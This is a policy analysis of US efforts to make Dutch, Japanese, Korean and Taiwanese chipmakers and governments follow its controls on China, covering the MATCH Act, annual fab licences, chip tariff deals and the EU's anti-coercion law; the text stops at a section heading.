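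But the cases differ in too many other ways to prove it. The compressor stations were worth $1.5 billion and supported jobs in depressed regions, while Toshiba Machine's sales came to about $28 million. Quieter Soviet submarines directly endangered allied navies, while martial law in Poland did not. The pipeline sanctions also took business from American companies, which gave Baldrige a reason to want them lifted, whereas an import ban would have fallen mainly on Toshiba.

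Other evidence counts against each half of the hypothesis. In August 1987, American intelligence agencies found strong but inconclusive signs that Toshiba Corporation itself had supplied microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe. The same CoCom rules applied and Congress was still threatening sanctions, but Japan, after promising an investigation, denied any wrongdoing. Agreeing on a rule is not much help when the partner can dispute whether it was broken.

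CoCom itself shows that pressure can also secure a new restriction. Several European governments had doubts about it, and the Office of Technology Assessment attributes its creation to US economic leverage. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Congress later threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods, though no administration ever carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Imposing a new rule is probably harder than enforcing an old one, but how much the partner stands to lose matters at least as much.

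### Why chips give Washington more leverage

The American technology in the pipeline turbines was concentrated in one component. Weinberger thought Alsthom would need at least two years to replace General Electric as a supplier, a long delay for a customer, though alliances last much longer. US export law did not cover Toshiba's and Kongsberg's products at all, as Bown (2023) points out, so Congress had to threaten to restrict the companies' access to the American market instead.

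American technology is much more widespread in chipmaking than it was in pipeline equipment in 1982, so Washington has a broader legal claim and can make a more damaging threat. Britain could order John Brown to deliver turbines because their American rotors had already arrived. The Dutch government could similarly order ASML to ship a finished machine, but it could not order American suppliers to provide parts for the next one.

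CoCom's members closed it in 1994, and today's partners have no common list that all of them have approved. No ally can veto an addition to the American list, but Washington can no longer accuse an ally of breaking a promise when it declines to adopt one. The MATCH Act's threat to allied toolmakers is therefore closer to the pipeline sanctions than to the Toshiba affair, although it would give governments 150 days to respond, compared with four days in 1982.

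## US pressure on Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking equipment

The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, but it could not stop the trade alone. Chinese factories that lost access to Applied Materials or Lam Research could still buy many similar tools from Japan's Tokyo Electron, and they had always bought their lithography machines from non-US companies, mostly ASML of the Netherlands. The United States has since tried to get the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose matching controls. At first it mainly negotiated, but in 2026 members of Congress proposed giving them a deadline.

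### The 2023 deal and the later exemptions

Negotiators from the three countries reached an understanding in January 2023. They did not publish it, so its content has to be inferred from what each government did next. Japan required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July. The Netherlands required them from September for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which project deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water to sharpen the image. Immersion machines are a generation behind extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, but a factory can still make advanced chips with them by exposing the same layer several times. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

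These controls differed from the American ones. Dutch and Japanese rules mostly list machines, while American rules also list customers and bar US companies from selling almost anything to certain Chinese plants. Tokyo Electron could therefore sell an unlisted etching tool to a plant that Lam Research could not supply. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the effort to align the three countries' controls has had "some success", but that American toolmakers still consider themselves at a competitive disadvantage.

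In October 2023, Washington used a zero de minimis threshold to claim authority over exports of two older immersion models that the Dutch rules had left out. The claim did not apply if the exporting country controlled those models itself. The Netherlands added both to its own export control list in September 2024, and from then on ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington for permission to export them.

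On 2 December 2024, the Commerce Department issued new, broader foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools bound for China, but exempted exports from about thirty countries that it expected to apply equivalent controls. The exemption covered Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. The department can withdraw it by amending its own regulation, so it can still claim jurisdiction over Dutch and Japanese machines.

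Whether this was coercion is debatable. The US demand was clear throughout, but evidence of a threat is thin for the 2023 deal. The evidence is better for 2024. In July of that year, Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies they might use the foreign direct product rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. The Dutch extended their controls less than two months later. They may have been coerced, or they may have acted because they shared some of Washington's concerns and preferred to do their own licensing.

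### The MATCH Act, day by day

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act would replace this arrangement with a timetable. The earliest public version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), a draft dated 27 March. It would work as follows, counting from the day the bill becomes law:

- At once, officials from the Commerce and State departments start asking every allied country that makes the equipment to match American controls.
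- By day 60, they give Congress a list of the equipment and Chinese plants at issue.
- By day 90, they brief Congress on the talks and on incentives that might help.
- By day 150, they either certify that all the allied suppliers have matched the controls or name those that have not. By then they must also have closed any gaps in the controls on American companies.
- They then claim authority over the named countries' exports. They ban sales to the listed plants, refuse licences for listed equipment bound for anywhere in China, and refuse permission to service machines in the listed plants.

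Officials could postpone the day-150 deadline once, by up to 90 days. To do so, they would have to certify that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls, and tell Congress what they had done to stop Chinese companies from stockpiling machines in the meantime.

The equipment list focuses on tools that China cannot make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. It includes all immersion lithography machines, whatever their performance. The listed plants include those making advanced chips and any plant connected with certain Chinese companies, such as Huawei. The draft exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, so Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers could keep supplying their plants there.

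The draft has a very wide legal reach. It sets the de minimis threshold at zero, so a single controlled American part would bring a machine under US authority. A foreign chip would also be enough if it was presumably designed or made with American technology.

Under the draft, Washington could also restrict how foreign toolmakers use essential American parts, instead of claiming jurisdiction over the finished machine. For example, ASML makes light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego. A US rule could allow their export only for machines that will not go to China, and the Dutch government would have no legal means of releasing them.

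Under the draft, officials "may" lift the controls if an ally gives in after the deadline, but they would not have to. If the ally later weakened its own rules, officials would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days of determining that it had done so. Making relief optional but reimposition mandatory is a poor way to persuade a government that doubts whether giving in will end the pressure. The act would expire after five years.

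### What the House scaled back and the Senate kept

Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill in the House on 2 April. Allies and American technology companies objected, and within two weeks he had circulated a narrower version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee used this version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), as the basis for its vote. Meanwhile, four senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which is closer to the March draft.

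| Provision | House draft, March | House committee text, April | Senate bill, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of equipment and plants | 60 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days |
| Export licences allies must adopt | Denial | Presumption of denial | Denial |
| Servicing machines in listed plants | Licence required, and denied | Licence required, with no policy of denial | Licence required, and denied |
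| American content that triggers US authority | Any controlled content | Any controlled content | Any content |

The committee text no longer names cryogenic etching tools, equipment for depositing cobalt, or tools for making vertical connections through a chip. It also drops a clause covering almost any joint venture or research partner of the listed Chinese companies. It keeps the nationwide restriction on immersion lithography, as Reuters reported. It also keeps the ban on foreign companies selling to plants of SMIC and two Chinese memory-chip makers where Washington already bars American tools.

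These changes helped some companies more than others. Lam Research, an American company, gained from the removal of cryogenic etching tools from the nationwide restrictions, as did Tokyo Electron, which also makes them. The most prominent nationwide restriction that remained fell on ASML, which makes immersion lithography machines. No American company makes these machines, which suggests that the American industry's complaints counted for more than the allies' did.

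The committee text would also explicitly bar officials from using the extension in a way that harms American companies' technology leadership relative to allied rivals. Another possible penalty it lists for allies that refuse is removing "existing license exemptions", which would undo the December 2024 concession.

The Senate bill is stricter in substance but more careful about diplomacy. It describes an agreement, supported by "positive incentives", as the best path to alignment, but it requires agencies only to assess these incentives for Congress, not to offer them. Before acting against an ally, officials would have to certify that talks had failed and that more delay would materially harm national security.

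The Senate bill also treats each ally separately. If Japan refused and the Netherlands complied, the American licence requirement for servicing would apply only to equipment under Japanese jurisdiction, whereas under the March House draft it would apply to machines from both countries.

### One Dutch machine in a Chinese plant

Suppose ASML sold SMIC an immersion machine in 2021, and the machine is now in a plant that makes advanced chips. After the deadline passes, part of the machine's light source wears out.

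If the Netherlands has complied with the March draft, ASML needs a Dutch licence to make the repair, and Dutch officials refuse it. The refusal covers remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice as well as sending an engineer, because the bill defines servicing to include them. SMIC cannot buy a replacement machine from ASML either, so its existing machine runs until it fails, unless SMIC finds someone else to repair it.

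If the Netherlands has refused to comply, no Dutch rule prevents the repair. But because the machine contains controlled American parts, ASML needs a US licence, which the Commerce Department will refuse. If ASML sends the engineer anyway, it risks US penalties. Even if the Dutch government ordered the repair, as Britain issued orders in 1982, ASML would still need the American light source.

The machine therefore goes unrepaired, and ASML loses the service revenue and the next sale, whether or not the Dutch government complies. Compliance would spare ASML only the legal risk, but the government could keep its own authority over Dutch exports. This complicates the earlier judgement that the bill is a clear case of coercion, because much of the commercial damage comes from the demand itself, even though the bill still links that demand to a loss.

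The threat in the House committee's text is milder, but it gives an ally a better reason to cooperate than the harsher one does. Servicing would need a licence, but there would be no policy of denial. Complying would let the Dutch government decide which repairs were harmless, instead of leaving those decisions to American officials. Dutch discretion would still be narrow, because Washington could reimpose its controls if it concluded that Dutch licensing had materially weakened them.

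### What ASML stands to lose

Estimates of ASML's exposure to China vary because they cover different periods. China supplied nearly a third of the company's revenue last year, according to Stanciuc. The Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) and IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) both put the current share at about 20%. Both estimates can be right if China's share has fallen in 2026.

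IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the highest estimate of the possible loss, at up to $9 billion in sales. That is about a quarter of ASML's total net sales for 2025, which were €32.7 billion (about $37 billion) including servicing. If China accounted for nearly a third of that total, sales there were worth about $12 billion, and a $9 billion loss would be most of them. At the current 20% share, China would account for only about $7.4 billion of the same total, less than the estimated loss.

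JP Morgan expects less damage. In early December, the bank cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because it expected Chinese sales of the less advanced machines to dry up if the restrictions took effect, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026). This figure is probably the most useful because it estimates the effect of the bill rather than the size of the market. A 10% drop in revenue would hurt the Netherlands' largest company but would not threaten its survival.

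### Objections and replies

The main Dutch objection is about who sets the restrictions. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that in November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", and that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Sjoerdsma also objected to the restrictions' scope, warning that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all.

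That warning goes further than the March House draft, which would let ASML keep supplying foreign-owned plants in China. The objection about authority is harder to answer. The Netherlands had already restricted its exports twice under American pressure, and it regained control over licensing two machines by doing so in 2024. If the MATCH Act became law, the Dutch would learn that matching one set of American controls does not protect them from the next demand.

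The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation rather than impose them on each other. The bill does begin with consultation, but the talks would have a fixed end date, and an ally could satisfy Washington only by adopting controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones.

Japanese objections are less visible. Both IO+ and 葉 note that Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon are exposed, but neither quotes a Japanese official. The Japanese government may be leaving the Dutch government to argue the case, or objecting in private. It also had less to object to after April, when the House committee dropped the nationwide curb on one of Tokyo Electron's products.

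ASML argues that the bill would defeat its own purpose. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese competitors to build their own tools faster. The Dutch parliament made a similar argument in a letter to Congress, warning that Washington risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

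The MATCH Act's sponsors expect the opposite. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast said that without the machines China could not make its own chips and probably would not be able to "for years to come". Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead Senate sponsor, argues that cutting off equipment is necessary to hold back China's chip industry.

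Both sides could be right over different periods. A cutoff would soon slow Chinese factories, but it would also push them to buy from Chinese toolmakers. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how quickly those toolmakers can produce a good immersion machine, which neither Dassen nor Mast settles. Dassen also has an obvious interest in the answer. But South Korea's experience after 2019 supports him to some extent, since buyers developed new suppliers once Japan had made the old ones look unreliable.

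The sponsors also argue that current controls have gaps and burden American companies unequally. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, says the bill is meant to stop the United States and its partners from selling adversaries "chokepoint" equipment that those adversaries cannot build themselves. It says the bill would close loopholes in servicing and in the treatment of particular Chinese companies. Baumgartner wants the allies to move "in lockstep".

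The argument about unequal burdens is persuasive for etching and deposition tools. If Lam Research is barred from supplying a Chinese plant but Tokyo Electron is not, Lam loses a sale and China still gets the capability. Matching Japanese controls would remove Tokyo Electron's advantage and make the American restriction more effective.

The commercial argument for the bill is much weaker for immersion lithography, where ASML is by far the dominant supplier and takes no sales from an American rival. The sponsors have to defend that part of the bill on security grounds alone. They have a reasonable case, because these machines are the best lithography tools China can buy. But the Netherlands would then bear most of the cost of a common security policy, and the bill offers it no compensation.

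The US record on its own export controls also makes it harder to ask allies for more. Reuters notes that the Trump administration had held back updates to its controls and loosened those on advanced chips, which is partly why Congress began writing its own restrictions. A Dutch official could complain, as Lord Cockfield did about American grain in 1982, that Washington was protecting its own exports while restricting its allies'. The sponsors of the congressional restrictions did not loosen the chip controls, but foreign governments have to deal with the United States as a whole.

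### Reassurance and its limits

The Netherlands tried cooperation before open opposition. Darroch reports that it joined Pax Silica in June 2026, hoping to show Congress that it was a reliable partner and didn't need further restrictions. The same month, Dutch ministers made their second trip to Washington in a short period to discuss the bill. Sjoerdsma was mainly irritated after talks with his American counterpart, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

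By November he was describing good progress. Then a controversy over Nvidia's chief executive and the possible smuggling of its chips to China led to new calls in Washington for tighter controls. ASML was not involved, but the bill affecting it gained support. Dutch diplomats could do well in talks with American officials and still lose ground in Congress because of accusations against an American company.

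The split between the White House and Congress makes it harder for allies to know whom to bargain with. An unnamed senior European official said in 葉's report that when European officials raised the bill, the White House replied that it was Congress's initiative. If that is accurate, the administration was neither making the threat nor taking responsibility for stopping it. It could still use the bill as leverage by telling allies that a voluntary agreement would be milder than the legislation.

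The Dutch have responded by lobbying Congress directly. Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced his own appeal in early December (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). Sjoerdsma cut short a trip to the Gulf to hold talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December, and said the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect".

He has also planned for the bill becoming law. The government will then ask Washington not to enforce it and will work with the EU to limit the damage, including by considering countermeasures, according to Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*. Ma writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with a strong incentive to exaggerate the dispute, but is relaying a Reuters report here. The EU has a law against economic coercion that might serve this purpose. Asking for non-enforcement is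 the more modest plan, and it would leave ASML dependent on the continued goodwill of American officials.

### The bill's position in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Supporters then looked for a larger bill to attach it to. In July, a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), said that senators would include the act in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so attaching the act would spare it a separate vote and make it harder for a president to veto.

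It is unclear which version would pass. News reports in November and December still describe a 150-day deadline, which matches the Senate bill and not the House committee's version. Darroch also writes that the bill would bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers, another feature of the stricter Senate text. If the Senate version became law on 31 December, allies would have until 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension. The House committee's version would give them until 28 August even without an extension.

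Congress was due to vote in December, while Republicans still held majorities in both houses. On 7 December, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks wanted the Senate to pass the defence bill's export-control provisions without delay. A day later, IO+ reported that the MATCH Act might slip to 2027 and that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought it was too broad and needed amending.

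A delay would help the Dutch, since bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January and the sponsors would have to start again. But the pressure would probably continue, because the bill's Senate sponsors include Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Gallego expects there to be enough support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

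## US licences and tariffs applied to Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers

The United States can hurt Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC by withholding American chipmaking tools from their plants in China and by imposing tariffs on the chips they export to the US. Since 2025, it has tightened the supply of tools and threatened a heavy tariff.

### What the plants in China need from the United States

Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes NAND, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi. DRAM is the faster working memory that is stacked to make high-bandwidth memory. According to industry estimates from around 2025, Xi'an produces roughly 40% of Samsung's NAND, and Wuxi produces a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM. Estimates for Dalian vary more, from about a fifth of SK Hynix's NAND to over a third. TSMC's Nanjing plant makes older kinds of processor and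 accounts for only a few per cent of the company's output.

All these plants use American tools. Since October 2022, suppliers have needed a US licence to send such tools or parts for them to any plant in China that makes advanced chips, whoever owns it.

If American parts and servicing stopped, a plant would first lose its ability to repair ordinary wear. Etching chambers erode as they run, so crews replace the inner parts on a schedule. Once the spares ran out, engineers would have to shut chambers down or take parts from other machines, and output would fall gradually.

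A plant that gets spare parts but no better machines declines more slowly than one that gets neither. Memory makers compete on cost per bit, and in NAND they cut that cost by stacking more layers of cells. SK Hynix is moving its NAND production from 176 layers to 238 and 321, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share listing. A plant stuck at 176 layers would have to sell at prices set by rivals with much lower costs.

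### From a standing authorisation to a yearly licence

SK Hynix got a one-year permission when the controls began. In October 2023 Washington gave both Korean companies much better terms by expanding their status as "validated end-users", which lets suppliers send listed goods to named plants without licences. The authorisation for Xi'an and Wuxi covered everything under US export rules that the plants needed to make memory, except extreme ultraviolet equipment and its parts, according to the Federal Register's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023). It had no end date. The Dalian plant, which SK Hynix had bought from Intel, had a narrower authorisation. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, published by the law firm, reports that TSMC's Nanjing plant had an authorisation that was never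 made public.

On 29 August 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would withdraw the Korean authorisations on 31 December. TSMC said its Nanjing plant would lose its authorisation on the same date. The department used a power to change export rules without advance notice or public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimated that the change would add 1,000 licence applications a year and 495 hours of paperwork, or just under half an hour each.

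At the end of December 2025, Washington granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences to ship chipmaking tools to China in 2026, according to The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025). TSMC also received an annual licence, which it said removed the need for individual licences for each supplier, according to Cao (2025), in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*. Each year, SK Hynix submits a plan listing the American equipment it expects to need. The licences limit quantities and exclude equipment for upgrading technology or adding capacity, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*.

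A plant with an annual licence loses its supply if the US government does not renew the licence, whereas a standing authorisation lasts until the government revokes it. In early November 2026, eight weeks before the current licences were due to expire, SK Hynix was still negotiating its permits for 2027.

SK Hynix also has obligations to China, whose regulators approved its purchase of Intel's NAND business on condition that it maintain production and reasonable prices for five years from December 2021. After that it can ask to be released. Until then, its ability to maintain the production China requires depends partly on equipment licensed by the United States.

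### The empty cleanroom in Dalian

The ban on expansion soon conflicted with Washington's wish for more chip plants at home. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York. In October 2026 it made the investment conditional on permission to send more American tools to Dalian (Chen 2026, *SK Hynix's Solidigm ties US$45B US NAND fab to Washington nod*). The company said extra production there would help pay for the American plants.

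The two sides disagreed about what counts as expansion. SK Hynix had built a cleanroom in Dalian in 2023 and left it empty. The company argued that putting tools into an existing room would not add capacity, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). The argument is weak because the tools were meant to make more memory.

Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August and redrafted their licence applications with the department's help. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler seemed excited about the New York plants at the first meeting, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). But in late October Kessler repeated that he did not want more American tools going to China for upgrades or expansion. The department never formally refused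 the licence. The Treasury, which would also have had to waive restrictions on American investment in China, said it would wait to see what Commerce did.

On 4 December Solidigm dropped the New York project. A spokesperson for the state's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path", according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The licences had still not been granted, but the project also faced other problems. NAND prices had fallen across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027. SK Hynix had also shelved a plan to raise money by listing Solidigm's shares.

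SK Hynix probably did not need Dalian's profits. Fortune (2026) reported that the company earned $26.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and raised the same amount from its American share listing in July. It had other uses for the money, including new plants in Korea, but the condition looks at least partly like a bargaining position, which Washington did not accept.

### Chip tariffs and the investment deals

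Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds threaten national security. The department began investigating chips in April 2025. In January 2026 President Trump used the law to put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI processors, with exemptions for uses such as American data centres. He held back a broader tariff that would have covered most of what Korea and Taiwan sell.

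The broader tariff remained a threat. According to SK Hynix's prospectus, the US government threatened a 100% tariff on all chip imports in August 2025 and again in January 2026, with exceptions for companies that commit to building chip plants in the United States. Two agreements set out how the United States would treat Taiwan and South Korea if it imposed the tariff.

The Taiwanese agreement came in January 2026, a day after the tariff on AI processors. Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government was to support another $250 billion with credit guarantees. In return, Washington cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15% and promised to exempt some imports from any Section 232 tariff on chips. A company building an American plant can import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the tariff, and 1.5 times once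 the plant is finished. For a plant designed for 20,000 wafers a month, the allowance falls from 50,000 wafers' worth of imports during construction to 30,000 afterwards, which gives the company a reason to start another plant.

In November 2025, South Korea agreed to $350 billion of investment, including $150 billion in shipbuilding, in exchange for a general tariff of 15%. On chips, the United States promised only terms no less favourable than those in any later deal covering at least as much chip trade. This clearly referred to Taiwan, but the text lets the United States decide which deals qualify.

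The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the president could not impose the general tariffs in these deals under the emergency law he had used. Trump replaced them the same day with a surcharge of 10%, later 15%, that was to last 150 days from 24 February. Both the original tariffs and the surcharge exempted chips. The ruling did not affect Section 232, and in July SK Hynix still listed the 100% tariff as a risk rather than a cost it was paying.

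### Security policy or extraction?

The US government presents the licence changes as ordinary export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) calls the old authorisations a "Biden-era loophole" that no American-owned plant enjoyed. The bureau promises licences to keep existing plants running but not to expand or upgrade them. The security argument for this has merit, since machines and skilled workers in China might one day serve Chinese chipmakers, whatever the plants' owners intend. The fairness argument is weaker, because Micron, the main American memory maker, has no wafer plant in China that could have used the authorisations.

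The case for the tariffs as industrial policy is also reasonable. The United States depends on chips from South Korea and Taiwan, and a war could cut off either supply. A tariff makes it more attractive to produce chips in the United States.

Critics say these policies burden the companies whose help Washington wants. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that pursuing foreign investment and restrictions on China at the same time risks imposing heavy commercial burdens on Korean chipmakers. Lee also notes that the state-run Global Times quickly used the Dalian dispute to urge Korean companies to resist American pressure. Such burdens are not necessarily coercive, so the table applies the three questions to each measure.

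| Measure | Demand | Threatened loss | Link | Coercion of a government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of standing authorisations, 2025 | None made publicly | Secure access to American tools | None visible except timing | Not shown |
| Annual licences | None made publicly of Seoul or Taipei | Parts and tools for the next year | None visible | Not shown, but it creates the means |
| Delay of tools for Dalian | Build plants in the United States | Growth in China | Weak, since an offer to build did not release the tools | Probably not |
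| Threat of a 100% chip tariff | Build plants in the United States | Sales in the American market | Explicit exemption for builders | Partly, as it is aimed mainly at companies |
| Taiwanese deal, 2026 | Investment and state credit guarantees | Higher general and chip tariffs | Lower rates and allowances in return | Yes |
| Korean deal, 2025 | $350 billion of investment | Higher general and chip tariffs | Lower rates in return | Yes |

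The timing of the 2025 withdrawal suggests that it may have been meant to put pressure on Korea. The department announced it four days after South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, met Trump in Washington, while the two governments were still arguing over the terms of Korean investment. But if the authorisations had been withdrawn for leverage, the department should have restored them after Korea's agreement that November, and it did not.

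Dalian is stronger evidence that the licences were not mainly a bargaining tool. An administration using them to obtain investment would have had strong reason to accept a $45 billion offer. Kessler's refusal fits the policy his department had announced more than a year earlier. The administration may also have been divided, or have found approval too politically risky after the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive.

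The tariff deals are different because governments made the promises. Taiwan changed its public policy by offering credit guarantees in return for relief from tariffs that Washington had imposed or threatened. US subsidies for chip plants also come with conditions, but a company that declines them loses nothing it already had. SK Hynix may receive up to $458 million for a packaging plant in Indiana, and companies that take such money cannot materially expand chip production in China for ten years.

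### Did the memory shortage give Korea and Taiwan bargaining power?

In 2026 Korea's position looked strong. SK Hynix said demand for its products had exceeded supply in recent quarters, and its first-quarter profit nearly matched its profit for all of 2025. Its high-bandwidth memory goes into almost every Nvidia processor. A 100% tariff on such memory, or on the processors TSMC makes, would have fallen heavily on the American companies building AI data centres.

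The tariff record is consistent with this kind of leverage. Washington repeatedly exempted chips from its general tariffs, twice threatened a 100% rate that it had not imposed by July, and gave Taiwanese companies large allowances. However, the first exemption came in April 2025, before the worst of the shortage, and covered chips from every country. American buyers' dependence on imported chips probably explains that exemption better than anything Seoul or Taipei did. Taiwan also had to promise heavy investment in return for its allowances, so its chokepoint may have reduced Washington's demands without ending them.

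The licences offer little evidence that high memory prices gave Korean chipmakers leverage. Washington granted the 2026 licences while prices were surging, but it had already promised in August 2025 to keep existing plants running. SK Hynix asked for more than that and was refused. Kessler held his position in late October, before NAND prices fell in November, so a weak market cannot explain the refusal.

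One likely reason is that SK Hynix was bargaining over the wrong product. In the first quarter of 2026 it had 56.4% of the high-bandwidth memory market but only 18.5% of the NAND market (Lee 2026, *SK Hynix to list on Nasdaq next month*), and NAND buyers can also turn to Samsung, Kioxia, Micron and Sandisk. SK Hynix offered a factory that Washington wanted but did not need, and did not link the request to its high-bandwidth memory, which American companies could not replace.

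Threatening to withhold memory from the United States would have been dangerous for SK Hynix. Its American sales subsidiaries brought in 64.7% of its first-quarter revenue, so carrying out the threat would have hurt the company at least as much as its customers. The prospectus also warns that customers facing shortages may complain to legislators and regulators, and in June buyers filed an antitrust suit in California over DRAM. A government could make the threat on a company's behalf, but the company would still suffer the consequences.

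The investment figures also suggest American pressure has had limited effect on SK Hynix. Its announced expansion in Korea totals about $710 billion over eight years, and barely 0.5% of its planned capital spending was meant for the United States, according to Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You*. That is roughly $3.6 billion, less than a tenth of what the New York plants would have cost.

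Samsung and SK Hynix are preparing for less reliable access to American tools. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that both are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. According to the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews (2026), they have also been testing Chinese tools, which cost 20–30% less than Western ones, in case Washington tightens its limits on exports and repairs. If those tools prove good enough for production, an American refusal to license tools would do the plants less harm, and Chinese toolmakers will gain two of the world's most demanding customers.

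## Europe's anti-coercion law and the idea of withholding chipmaking machines

South Korea and Taiwan each faced American tariffs and licences alone, but the Netherlands belongs to the European Union, which has a law for answering economic pressure on any of its members. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), usually called the Anti-Coercion Instrument, lets the EU respond with its own trade restrictions, which could include limits on exports of ASML's chipmaking machines.

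The law applies to every state outside the EU, so it covers the United States, Japan and South Korea as well as China. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*, discussion began after the first Trump administration put tariffs on European steel and threatened companies building a Russian gas pipeline. The immediate catalyst came in 2021, when China restricted trade with Lithuania over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius. The US part in this history complicates the German broadcaster DW's claim that the EU never meant the law for its closest allies.

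### What counts as coercion, and how long a response takes

Under the regulation, coercion exists when a country applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The measure must also interfere in "legitimate sovereign choices". This is close to the test of a demand, a threatened loss and a link between them, but EU officials must also weigh factors such as how severe the measure is, whether the other country has an internationally recognised concern, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter.

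Washington could use the last two factors to defend the MATCH Act. It could argue that keeping advanced chipmaking tools from China is a matter of international security, and that the bill starts with months of talks. The EU could reply that those talks allow only one outcome, and that its own controls already work. Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, insisted in November that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

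| Stage | Who decides | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the measure | European Commission | Up to 4 months |
| Finding that it is coercion | Council of member governments | 8 weeks, or 10 at most |
| Talks, and assessing whether to respond | Commission | Up to 6 months |
| Approving countermeasures | Commission and a committee of member states | No set limit |
| Delay before countermeasures apply | Commission | Up to 3 months |

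If every stage with a time limit took its usual maximum, the first countermeasure would come about 15 months after the examination began. The Commission can move faster, and the Council can take longer if it gives reasons. If the coercion is still a threat, the EU can complete the procedure, but its countermeasures start only when the other country carries out the threat.

Member states effectively vote twice. The Council's finding needs a qualified majority, which means 55% of the member states (15 of 27) representing 65% of the EU's population. The committee then votes on the countermeasures, and the Commission cannot adopt them if the committee reaches no opinion. No single government has a veto, whereas any one can block ordinary EU sanctions.

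The permitted countermeasures include tariffs, limits on services and investment, and exclusion from public contracts. The EU can also tax or restrict exports, even of goods already under export control. The response must not exceed the injury to the EU, and the Commission must suspend it if the other country suspends the coercion.

### The Greenland tariff threats

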